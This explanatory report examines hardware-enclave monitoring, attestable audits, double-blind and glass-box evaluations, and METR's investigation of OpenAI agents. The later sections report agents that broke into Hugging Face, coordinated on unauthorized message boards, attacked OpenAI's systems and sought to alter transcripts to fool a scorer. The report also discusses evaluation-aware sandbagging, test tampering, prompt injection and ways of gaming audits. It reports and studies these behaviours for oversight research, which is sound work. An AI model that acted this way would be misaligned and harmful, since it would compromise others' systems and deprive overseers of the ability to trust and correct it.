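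Cryptography already solves that problem efficiently. A model becomes useful when nobody can write the question as a formula. For example, a regulator may want to know whether a company stores its customers' data safely, while the company wants to keep its code secret. Under the proposal, both approve a prompt and build it into the system. The model then reads the code and the database but can output only "YES" or "NO". Shumailov and colleagues also suggest that a public model could examine an operator's secret software during attestation, which would give users some assurance about code they cannot read.

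All this assumes that the model keeps nothing from one inspection to the next, that the system restricts where information can go in a way the parties can verify, and that the model is trustworthy and good enough at the task. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues considered each of these only partly achievable. For instance, Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors had no mechanism to guarantee that nothing remained from earlier work, so an operator might have to switch them off and on between inspections.

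They also gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model of the time, a thousand puzzles in which it had to check whether every pair of linked points in a network had different colors. It was right only 35% of the time, though it wrote correct code for the check more often than that. Current models are far stronger, but ordinary code is still the better choice for a question that has an exact answer.

Even a much better model would not provide cryptographic proof, because "stores data in a way that would endanger customers" is not a precise function, and nobody can prove that a model computes it correctly. Shumailov and colleagues accept that their guarantees are weaker for this reason.

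### From a signed plan to one bit

Rinberg's prototype turns the idea into working software. Its plans are sequences of steps. Some steps are short pieces of ordinary code, which both parties sign word for word. Others call a language model, and for these the plan names the exact model and the written policy that the step must satisfy. For the bank, the process could work as follows:

1. The bank and the provider negotiate a plan and sign it. The plan allows queries about cyber and biological misuse only, and lets each weekly run release one bit.
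2. The enclave creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one with its attestation. The hardware ties the private key to that program on that chip, so other software cannot recover it.
3. The provider encrypts each request and reply with the public key and stores only the encrypted copy.
4. Once a week, the provider submits a query, such as "Does this conversation seek help in breaking into a computer?" The model compares the query with the published policy and returns "valid" or "invalid". An invalid query ends the run.
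5. If the query is valid, the program decrypts the logs inside the enclave, and the model applies the query to them.
6. A filter written in fixed code combines the results and releases 1 if anything matched or 0 if nothing did.

The companion paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, adds that any change of scope requires new signatures from both parties.

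With an ordinary scanner, the provider can change the query without changing the attested program. Here the query still arrives as data, but the attested program applies it only after the model has compared it with the policy. The bank does not need to see the query, so the provider can keep its wording secret from attackers even though the policy that limits it is public.

The provider also gets a log that it can search for attacks spread over several days. Rinberg calls the arrangement "ZDR-lite" because the provider retains the text but cannot read the stored copy. A court that demanded the logs would get only encrypted files, unless it had authority over both parties and ordered them to sign a plan releasing the text.

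The prototype comes with a different example, in which a user uploads her own chat messages and an AI company may ask only what percentage are about work. The output filter searches for personal details, withholds any group smaller than three, and releases the totals.

Such a scan would not take much computing time. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a similar system on an Nvidia H100. One of their models, with eight billion parameters, took 1.9 seconds to answer a question about a short document, or 0.26 seconds per question when it handled eight at once. At the faster speed, one processor would process the bank's 70,000 weekly requests in about five hours. Producing the signed evidence added at most 0.13% to the running time in this test. The example plan in Rinberg's prototype uses a model about four times as large, which would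 take longer.

The prototype is only a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data, and plans may disappear when the enclave restarts. Nobody with a real interest in breaking its protections has tested it.

### Why fixed code controls the output

An enclave keeps the operator from reading the data, but a model that answers in free text can still reveal the data. Duddu and He tested this by marking certain details in documents, such as names, as secret and then asking three models questions designed to extract them. Two models repeated secret details in every answer, and the third did so in 57% of its answers.

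Duddu and He then retrained the models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. With both defenses, about 1% of answers to the hostile questions still repeated a secret word for word. When they also counted paraphrases and included indirect requests for a secret, the worst rate was 5%. At that rate, an inspector who asked 40 such questions could expect two leaks. Duddu and He present these results as measurements, not as a guarantee.

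If the filter can release only 0 or 1, at most one bit leaves the enclave, even if the model writes out an entire merger memo. The program also has to release the bit at a fixed time, because a delay that depends on the data would reveal additional information.

### Fifty-two bits a year

One yes-or-no answer a week gives the provider at most 52 bits a year. An 80-character line of text takes 640 bits at eight bits per character, so the provider could not copy even one sentence of the bank's traffic this way.

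However, 52 bits are more than enough to find one person. Suppose a provider keeps the logs of 1,048,576 customers in a box like this and wants to know which of them is talking to a journalist. It numbers the customers and asks whether the one it wants is in the first half of the list. The answer leaves 524,288 candidates. The provider then asks about half of those, and so on. Since

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576,$$

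Twenty answers narrow the search to a single customer. At one answer a week, this takes less than five months and uses fewer than half of the year's bits.

The parties therefore have to limit which questions are asked as well as how many. The policy check should reject a question about journalists, but checking the topic isn't enough. "Does anyone in the first half of the list seek help with malware?" is about cyber misuse, but a series of such questions would single out a customer. The plan also needs to specify which records each query covers and whether the provider may write a new query after seeing the previous answer.

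Restricting which questions the provider can ask is also not enough on its own. If the provider could ask one approved question about each of the bank's conversations separately, it would get thousands of answers a day and could label every conversation.

With both limits in place, the provider learns much less than 52 bits. An answer carries a full bit only when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If a fixed question about misuse gets a "yes" in 1% of weeks, each answer carries on average

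$$0.01\log_2\frac{1}{0.01} + 0.99\log_2\frac{1}{0.99} \approx 0.08 \text{ bits},$$

or about four bits a year. A provider free to choose its questions could design each one to split the possibilities evenly and so obtain all 52.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) applies a similar limit to inspections of secret software. An outside party can ask up to 40 questions of a model that runs in an enclave and reads the owner's files. The model can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits, so a session can release at most 80 bits. Rowstron argues that this makes it infeasible to extract a 256-bit encryption key. That is true of one session, but four sessions could release 320 bits, so to prevent extraction the owner would have to count questions across all of an inspector's sessions.

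### Appeals and their ledger

A single weekly bit is useful only if the classifier makes very few mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the bank's requests, it would make about seven such errors a week. The chance of at least one would be over 99.9%, so the provider would see a 1 practically every week and learn almost nothing from it. Even at one false flag per million requests, the bank would face three or four false alarms a year.

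Rinberg proposes an appeals process for wrong flags. He argues that if a flag is wrong, some context should exist that shows this, and the flagged party has every reason to produce it. That party can propose a small change to the data that removes the flag, such as correcting a typing error, and have the program run again. Or it can propose another question whose answer would explain the first answer.

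For example, the bank's deal team might give a takeover the code name Hemlock and ask the AI for help with the timing of "the Hemlock delivery". If the model flagged this as a poisoning, the bank could propose the question "Is Hemlock the name of a transaction in these messages?" The enclave evaluates the appeal under prompts both parties have signed. The provider does not see the conversation and cannot use the appeal to ask about something else. But the bank has to know which conversation was flagged, so the plan would need a separate way to tell it.

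A guilty party could abuse this process by trying one edit after another until the flag disappeared. To discourage that, the design includes a public, append-only ledger for each plan that records rejected queries and every appeal, successful or not. A language model in the enclave adds a few words summarizing each successful appeal, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." An honest bank's ledger would show an occasional quick correction, while a long series of rejected appeals would look suspicious.

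The ledger cannot record what happens outside the enclave, though. Because the model is open, a guilty party could try a thousand edits on its own copy of the model and submit only the one that worked. The summaries also bypass the output limit. The example above has 28 characters, or 224 bits at eight bits each, which is more than four years' worth of weekly answers. Its information content is much lower, but a cautious bank would insist that the model choose from a short list of standard phrases.

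Rinberg suggests that a reliable appeals process would allow a more sensitive classifier, since the parties could clear up false alarms afterwards. Such a classifier would be less likely to miss an attack, but the bank would have more appeals to prepare. Some innocent requests will also have no context that shows they were innocent. For example, an employee who asked about malware out of curiosity may have nothing to show except the conversation that the model has already flagged.

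### What the code enforces and what the model decides

| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Which program runs? | Attestation |
| Has the plan changed? | Both parties' signatures |
| Who can read the stored logs? | A key that only the attested program can use |
| How much information does a run release? | Fixed code |
| Does the query fall within the policy? | The language model |
| Does a conversation match the query? | The language model |
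| Does an appeal succeed? | The language model |

The first four answers are as dependable as the enclave and the code that the parties reviewed. The other three depend on how a model interprets ordinary language. The companion paper says the program never evaluates queries outside the agreed scope, but this is true only if the model recognizes them. For example, a model might well accept a query about "attempts to avoid internal controls" as a cyber query. That query could find an intruder disabling the bank's alarms, but it could also find an employee asking how to report wrongdoing to a regulator without telling a manager.

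The parties could avoid the problem by putting the exact query in the plan, as Shumailov and colleagues proposed for the regulator. The model would then have no scope to judge. But the bank would see the provider's wording and would have to sign every revision, which would be slow when attackers change their methods. The prototype includes tools for comparing how many true matches and false alarms different prompts produce, so the parties can at least test the model on sample texts before signing.

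Rowstron's experiments give some idea of how far to trust a model's verdicts. He took the published code of 21 computer science papers, treated it as secret, and used his system to check whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. When he repeated the audits with a wrong paper chosen at random, as a control, the system correctly answered "no" on both counts for all 21 codebases. In an audit of Rowstron's own unfinished software, it flagged that the code lacked the limit on questions described in his draft.

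The system was less consistent on questions that called for an opinion. Three of these concerned only the code, such as whether it was complete or of production quality. The code was the same in both rounds, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed. Rowstron thinks these were borderline cases, which is plausible, but a company that failed an audit on one would have good reason to object. The experiments also only simulated the enclave. They used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a large commercial model that received the material over the internet, and a smaller open model inside a real enclave might do worse.

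Even an excellent model can lack the information it needs. Rinberg's example is working out how scheduling software divides up a developer's computers, which may depend on facts that nobody has put in the box.

### Falsified records and a model that both sides can study

In discussion of the prototype, one commenter objected that a party who submits its own data can easily tamper with it. The bank has little opportunity to tamper with its requests, since the provider receives them directly. It has more opportunity when it appeals, because it could add a false entry to its staff directory to show that an intruder was an authorized tester. A developer under inspection might supply all the evidence, and could leave out training records that would embarrass it.

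The commenter proposed connecting the box directly to the developer's data center, where it could make many queries of its own. Faking consistent answers from thousands of machines is harder than editing one file. But the developer would still control those machines, and such wide access would make the output limit more important.

In Rowstron's system, the owner commits to its data by sending the enclave a hash of every file before the first question. If a file doesn't match its hash, the audit stops, so the owner cannot change a file in response to a question. The owner and the enclave also sign a running hash of everything they exchange, so a false file leaves evidence with the owner's signature on it. Neither step shows whether the files were true when the owner hashed them.

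*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the developer commits to its records closer to the events they document. The inspector receives signed hashes of the records and can later demand a random selection of the originals, which the developer must enter into a secure environment to be examined. Because the developer doesn't know which records the inspector will choose, it would have to falsify all the relevant ones consistently to avoid being caught. The design also includes devices that tap the data center's network, and it repeats computations to check the results, so the inspector can compare the records with evidence other than the developer's word.

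Another objection is that both parties need to inspect the open model before they can trust it, but a party with a copy can also search privately for inputs that the model misjudges. Shumailov and colleagues had raised the same problem. Rinberg proposes that the plan list several interchangeable models and let the enclave pick one at random for each run, so that a manipulated input would have to work on all of them. Each party could also add its own secret detector for manipulated inputs, which the other party could not test its inputs against in advance. These measures would make cheating harder, but models trained on similar data often make similar mistakes, and somebody has to prevent each secret detector from leaking data.

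The commenter suggested keeping the model itself secret, as long as the inspector trusted it. The inspected party would then have reason to worry that the model had a hidden second purpose. A regulator's model could report a violation whenever it detected a developer using a certain training technique. The developer might win its appeal, but the regulator would already have learned about the technique from the false alarm. To reduce this risk, the commenter proposed using five models from five companies in different countries and releasing an answer only if at least three agreed, so that three of the companies would have to conspire to send a secret signal.

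### Inspections outside the box

Like the other methods, the box cannot rule out an undeclared second scan. The provider still reads each request before encrypting the log, and could copy the request to another scanner without affecting the box's attestations, weekly answers or ledger.

An evaluator has the same difficulty with a developer, which could train another model on machines that the box never examines. Gloria Z distinguishes whether a developer's declarations are accurate and comply with the rules from whether they are complete, and shows how small an omission can matter. An operator who concealed 1% of the capacity of a data center with 10,000 processors, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, could carry out roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days. That is about the strict limit on training in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,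 a research group concerned with AI risk.

Rinberg's remedy is to have a human evaluator visit the site periodically. The evaluator would get access to the developer's data and part of its code, and would use it to decide which questions were worth asking, such as whether the developer trains its models on their own written reasoning. The evaluator would turn that question into a plan, check that the box received data from the real training system, and leave the box to release one bit a week. On each later visit, the evaluator would confirm that the box was still connected to the systems in use and look for new activities that it didn't cover.

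Between visits, the developer could move the relevant work to another system. If the evaluator came every 13 weeks, a change made just after one visit could go unnoticed for three months. Unannounced visits would make this riskier for the developer. Even during a visit, an evaluator who can see only part of the code could miss a second training system. The assurance that nothing else is happening therefore depends on how much the evaluator can see and how well they search.

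Giving the evaluator wider access also exposes the developer more, because the 52-bit limit on the box doesn't restrict what a visitor remembers. A provider could not admit a visitor from every customer, so the banks would probably have to share one evaluator and trust that person's report.

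## Testing a developer's model inside an enclave: Attestable Audits and glass-box evaluation

An evaluator has to run a model to find out whether it can break into computers, and the developer and evaluator then both have secrets to protect. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without its safeguards or sell it to a rival. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer that had read the evaluator's questions could train the model to do badly on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this conflict a mutual privacy problem.

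Normally one side has to reveal its secret to the other. It is usually the evaluator, which sends its questions through the developer's API and relies on a promise that nobody will keep them. Even an honest developer can break that promise by accident if logged questions end up in its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. An enclave can hold the model and the questions together without showing either party the other's secret.

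### From an agreed test to a signed score

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, worked out a full protocol for such a test:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and a set of test questions. The developer sees neither.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image and publishes an encryption key with its attestation, which the developer and the auditor both check.
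3. The developer encrypts the model for that enclave and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the code and questions.
4. The enclave runs the code against the model in a sandbox, a compartment that keeps both parties' software away from the part of the program that measures and signs. The code produces a single overall result, such as a percentage.
5. The enclave signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions. It publishes the statement in a transparency log and shuts down.
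6. To serve customers, the developer loads the model into another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each reply comes back with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

The last step addresses a weakness of zero-knowledge audits such as ZkAudit, in which a provider can pass with one model and then serve another unless it proves every answer. An enclave only has to sign each reply, which takes very little computation. A customer who receives a dangerous answer can show the signed reply to a regulator as evidence that the audited model produced it.

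### Why the prototype was slow

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, with four processor cores and no graphics processor (GPU). The enclave had too little memory for a large model, so they tested Llama 3.1 8B compressed to four bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; XSum, a test of summarizing news articles; and ToxicChat, a set of user messages, some meant to provoke toxic replies.

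| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor. Nearly all of the difference comes from renting a machine twice the size, which the researchers needed because part of the machine has to stay outside the enclave. The computation was only about 10% slower. Schnabl and colleagues also give a cost of 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but by their own prices that is the cost of the ordinary processor, and the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

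The test is therefore expensive mostly because the enclave lacks a GPU, and encryption adds very little to the cost. A test with 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take a month and cost $290 in this enclave, compared with seven hours and $6 on the GPU. Enclaves that include a GPU remove most of this gap.

The compression is a more serious problem because the audited copy may behave differently from the model the developer serves. In an optional step of the protocol, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement linking the two versions, so the developer can serve the full model and cite an audit of the compressed one. But the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit one. In a test of hacking skill, it might have failed tasks that the full model could do. The toxicity scores don't show whether the two versions are equally safe, since they amount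 to 12 toxic replies out of 500 for one and 13 for the other.

Everyone also has to trust the maker of the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a result harder to forge but the secrets easier to steal. Suppose three types of enclave each have a 2% chance of being broken, independently of one another. A forger who had to fool all three would succeed with a probability of 0.02³, or 0.0008%. A thief needs to break only one, and the chance of that rises from 2% to

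$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%.$$

A developer with valuable weights would probably prefer one enclave, while a skeptical public would prefer three.

### Two pilots with real organizations

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined ran a small trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes it as the first practical two-organization test of enclaves on Nvidia's H100 processor. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions.

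Each organization also supplied a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write and debug the test code against the mocks. Both sides then reviewed the code, signed it, and sent the real assets to an enclave in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the code, returned the result and shut down.

With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation, and they would presumably have taken longer if real secrets had been involved. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a new commercial model.

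A trial with real secrets followed in August 2026, when Google DeepMind let two evaluators test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, in an H100 enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had ever processed. These covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content harmful in Singapore. AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the replies and had its own staff grade them.

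The code was the hardest part, because the evaluator wants to be sure that the developer's software doesn't copy the questions out of the enclave, and the developer doesn't want to show how its model works. Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers, for example, but nothing that can open a connection or send data over a network.

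Google did not manage this for all of its code. Gemini relies on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI could not inspect everything, which it knew when it accepted the arrangement. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report, and outsiders could not reproduce each build of the operating system.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. That is probably true, but the evaluators could not fully verify it themselves. *Double Blind Evals* explains that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer from which the evaluators were hiding their prompts.

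The pilot still gave considerably more assurance than a promise not to keep logs. To keep a copy, Google would have had to hide copying code in the uninspected part or falsify an attestation. Neither is likely to happen by accident, and accidental leaks into training data are a more common worry than deliberate copying.

NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

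### Why evaluators want to look inside

In both pilots and in the Attestable Audits prototype, the evaluator could only question the model and read its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this black-box access and says most current outside evaluations rely on it. Black-box access works poorly if the model can tell that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use very reliably. Some reason about how to respond, and may then underperform on a test of dangerous skills or appear more cooperative than they are.

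Keeping the questions secret prevents the developer from training on them, but an unseen question can still look like a test to the model. Evaluators can detect this when the model's written reasoning mentions being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators also need access to the model's internals because the written reasoning may never mention it.

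The most useful internal signals are activations, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next as it processes a token. An evaluator could record the activations for a thousand requests that look like tests and a thousand ordinary ones, and average each group. The difference between the averages is a list of numbers *v* that roughly represents "this looks like a test". While the model works on a new question, the evaluator subtracts some multiple *c* of it from the activations *h*:

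$$h' = h - c\,v.$$

If the model now writes an attack program that it had seemed unable to write, its first answer understated its ability. This method is called steering, and Apollo Research says that evaluators used it on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *v* may also capture other differences between the two groups of requests, such as their length or formality, so evaluators need to interpret the result carefully.

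Evaluators with access to a model's internals can also test a developer's claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from it. A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may have lost the information or only learned not to repeat it, and an evaluator who sees only its outputs cannot tell which. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators must understand a model's internals to uncover such latent risks.

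Developers have good reason to refuse evaluators full internal access to their models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says such access allows the most accurate evaluations, but that activations and gradients make a model easier to reverse-engineer. (A gradient shows how a small change in one number would affect the output.) With enough activations and gradients, an evaluator might recover parts of the model or even its weights.

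### The glass-box proposal

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes letting evaluators measure a model's internals without being able to extract the model. An enclave holds the model, and a standard interface inside the enclave carries out the measurements and returns analytical signals without the raw parameters. All output passes through a controlled exit, which is supposed to limit the risk that somebody could reconstruct the model. Developers could choose among three ways of deploying the system, depending on whom they trust.

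The proposal rates the enclave technology as ready for production, but the measurement interface is only a design that still has to be built and tested. The abstract states the bound in words, without a figure in bits or any other unit.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested an architecture of this kind. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclaves, describes the trial. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 processors, using vllm-lens, a measurement tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The architecture lets an evaluator record activations, steer the model, compute gradients, and see which specialized parts of the model handle each token.

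Running in an enclave slowed the measured model by 33–38%, compared with about 7% for GLM-5.1 without measurement. A GPU normally records the hundreds of operations needed for one token and replays them on a single instruction from the main processor. The measurement tool has to copy activations between layers, which a replay would skip, so the main processor must issue every operation separately. This creates far more traffic between the two processors, and encrypting it in the enclave slows the model.

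The percentage doesn't include a larger slowdown from the measurement itself. In one comparison, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 0.494 seconds in an enclave, 1.567 seconds with the measurement tool, and 2.168 seconds with both, nearly five times as long as normal. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect to recover some of this time by using the slow method only for the layers that the evaluator is measuring. For an evaluation that runs for a few days, even a fivefold slowdown is probably acceptable.

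The trial therefore answers the question of speed for a very large model. Tinfoil's account mentions no attempt to rebuild weights from the permitted measurements, which leaves open whether the exit controls would stop a determined thief. An open-weight model would suit such an experiment, because the attacker could check the rebuilt weights against the originals without exposing a secret.

### How much of a model fits in a report

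A cap on the size of the evaluator's report gives the developer some protection even against measurements that nobody has thought of. A model with a trillion parameters at eight bits each contains

$$10^{12} \times 8 = 8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits},$$

or one terabyte. A one-megabyte report has eight million bits, so even if the evaluator filled it with nothing but weights, it would hold a millionth of them. At one report a week, copying the model would take about 19,000 years. Compressing the weights to four bits would halve that, which hardly helps the thief.

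Raw activations would quickly exceed this limit. Suppose the model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 activations per layer for each token, at 16 bits each. A single token yields two megabytes, twice the size of the whole report. The test with 10,000 answers of 500 tokens would yield ten terabytes, ten times the size of the model. A record that large might not contain the weights in usable form, but its size would no longer rule that out. The evaluator therefore has to analyze the activations inside the enclave and take out only conclusions, for example that the model showed signs of recognizing a test in 3% of its answers.

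The limit protects short secrets much less. A rival needs ten bits to learn which of 1,024 plausible sizes a model has, and five bits to learn which training method from a list of 32 was used. The one-megabyte report also has room for 12,500 sentences of 80 characters, any of which could describe a new method. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers may regard even the size of the weights or of the software that serves them as highly sensitive.

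Some of these secrets could leak before anyone writes a report. Encryption does not hide an upload's size, so whoever runs the enclave can see that the developer sent about a terabyte, unless the developer pads every upload to a standard size. The number of processors and the running time are also clues, and the 2024 pilot's organizers warned that the timing of messages between processors could reveal more in a large cluster.

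Even a single score can leak a little information about the model. A percentage with two decimal places has 10,001 possible values, or about 13 bits. In Attestable Audits the developer does not see the audit code, so a dishonest auditor could in principle write code that measured the width of the model's layers and hid the answer in the last two digits. A score of 73.42% would then mean "about 73%, and width number 42". The approved list of functions from the Google pilot wouldn't prevent this, because the code would send only the result it was supposed to send. Rounding to whole percentages would leave under seven bits, and reporting only pass or fail would leave one.

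The evaluator needs an even tighter limit on what reaches the developer. A secret test of 1,000 questions with 500 characters each comes to four million bits, or half a megabyte. A report limited to a millionth of the size of the weights could still hold the whole test twice. If the developer receives a copy of the results, it should get scores but not transcripts.

An output limit protects secrets that are much longer than the report, such as the weights, the training data or a large body of source code, but not short ones, such as the model's size, a training method or an embarrassing finding. To protect short secrets, the developer has to control which computations the evaluator may run, either by reviewing the code or by trusting someone else to review it. Once an evaluator has legitimately learned a short secret, only a contract restricts how the evaluator uses it. These may be the secrets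 the developer cares about most, since a competitor able to train its own large model might gain more from one good idea than from a few gigabytes of another developer's weights.

### What a valid score leaves open

The signature on an audit result proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test was any good. NIST describes a form of cheating in which a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and its implementation. For example, a model asked to repair a program might change the program's tests so that they always pass, and an enclave would still sign the resulting perfect score.

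The score also depends on the tools, prompting and budget that the evaluator gives the model, and OpenAI recommends that reports state all three. A model that fails to break into a server in ten minutes might succeed in ten hours with better software. The hash of the audit code fixes these choices, but a customer who sees only the hash cannot judge them.

Secrecy makes a bad test harder to catch, as it did with Apple's list of photos. In Attestable Audits, the regulator reads the questions on the public's behalf. An auditor could also publish each test after retiring it. Anyone could then hash the old questions, compare the result with the log, and judge how informative the developer's score had been.

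A developer can also choose which result people see. *Double Blind Evals* cites a study reporting that one leading lab tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer. If 27 versions all had a true score of 60% on a 500-question test, and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 64% by chance. The log in Attestable Audits helps because the enclave publishes each result itself. But in the system that Google's pilot used, whichever party launches the enclave can switch it off, and could do so before publication if it learned of a bad score early. Logging the start of every audit would at least show that a result was missing.

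Question-and-answer tests cover little of what an agent does when it can use tools. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment for testing AI systems before they reach the market, but does not specify the technology. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a sandbox built with enclaves and argues that an enclave alone is not enough, because it does not check whether the model's behavior complies with any rule. The system turns each task into a signed list of expected tool calls, permitted system operations and applicable laws. If an agent's task is to summarize product reviews and email the summary, and a malicious review tells it to open private files, a monitor blocks the attempt. Several regulators can independently check the signed record of these decisions, and producing the evidence added less than 1% to the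 running time. But a language model judges whether an action complies with data protection law, so the record can prove what the judge decided but not that it was right.

Finally, the developer could prepare a special model for the audit, such as one given extra training to refuse dangerous requests. The hash comparison would expose the substitution, but only to customers whose requests go to an enclave rather than an ordinary API and whose software checks the signature. The same weights may also behave differently after deployment if the developer changes the standing instructions, adds tools or removes a filter, so the audit would have to cover these too.

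Even an honest developer would need a new audit after every update, because changing one parameter gives the model a new hash that no longer matches the audited one. No one can tell from the hash whether an update was a minor correction or made the model much better at breaking into computers, so a developer that updated its model every two weeks would need 26 audits a year.

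## People admitted to inspect: METR's agreements and the European Commission's powers

An enclave can run a test, sign the score and erase everything else when it shuts down. A human evaluator can follow up on an odd answer, but no output limit covers what that person remembers. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless gave evaluators from METR, a nonprofit, a great deal of access in 2026, all of it by agreement. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to demand access.

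### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor from the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

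The parties agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The first six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the unauthorized message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, so the investigators could say very little about the company's conduct, though they could say a lot about the agents'.

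Within that scope, they received 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had used to plan the attack, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model.

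METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. It needed them because most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each had only three million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than a century to read them all.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the attackers had also run on. METR reports that these agents made errors and often sided with the agent they were reading about, and that it could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI thus supplied the records, the computing power and the model used to read the records. Another company's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI might have had to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

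### Questions nobody had thought to ask

The original plan was a two-day visit. For its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that used the message board without joining the attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for a third visit, chosen by a simple search for the message board's name. METR already had some of these.

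On the third visit, the investigators also corrected a basic misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of some large project. It was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. Probably no one could have written a question in advance that would have caught this mistake.

METR's finding on the fifth question, about concealment, is the best argument for admitting people. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, but in the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool an automated scorer. They believed that it would check the transcripts to see how they had solved their tasks, although OpenAI had never switched on such a check. A system that releases one bit could have correctly answered "yes" to the question, but the reader would probably have assumed that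 the agents were hiding from their human supervisors.

People can also test whether the records they receive are complete. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. If OpenAI had left out the transcripts behind a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 would have had no match. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

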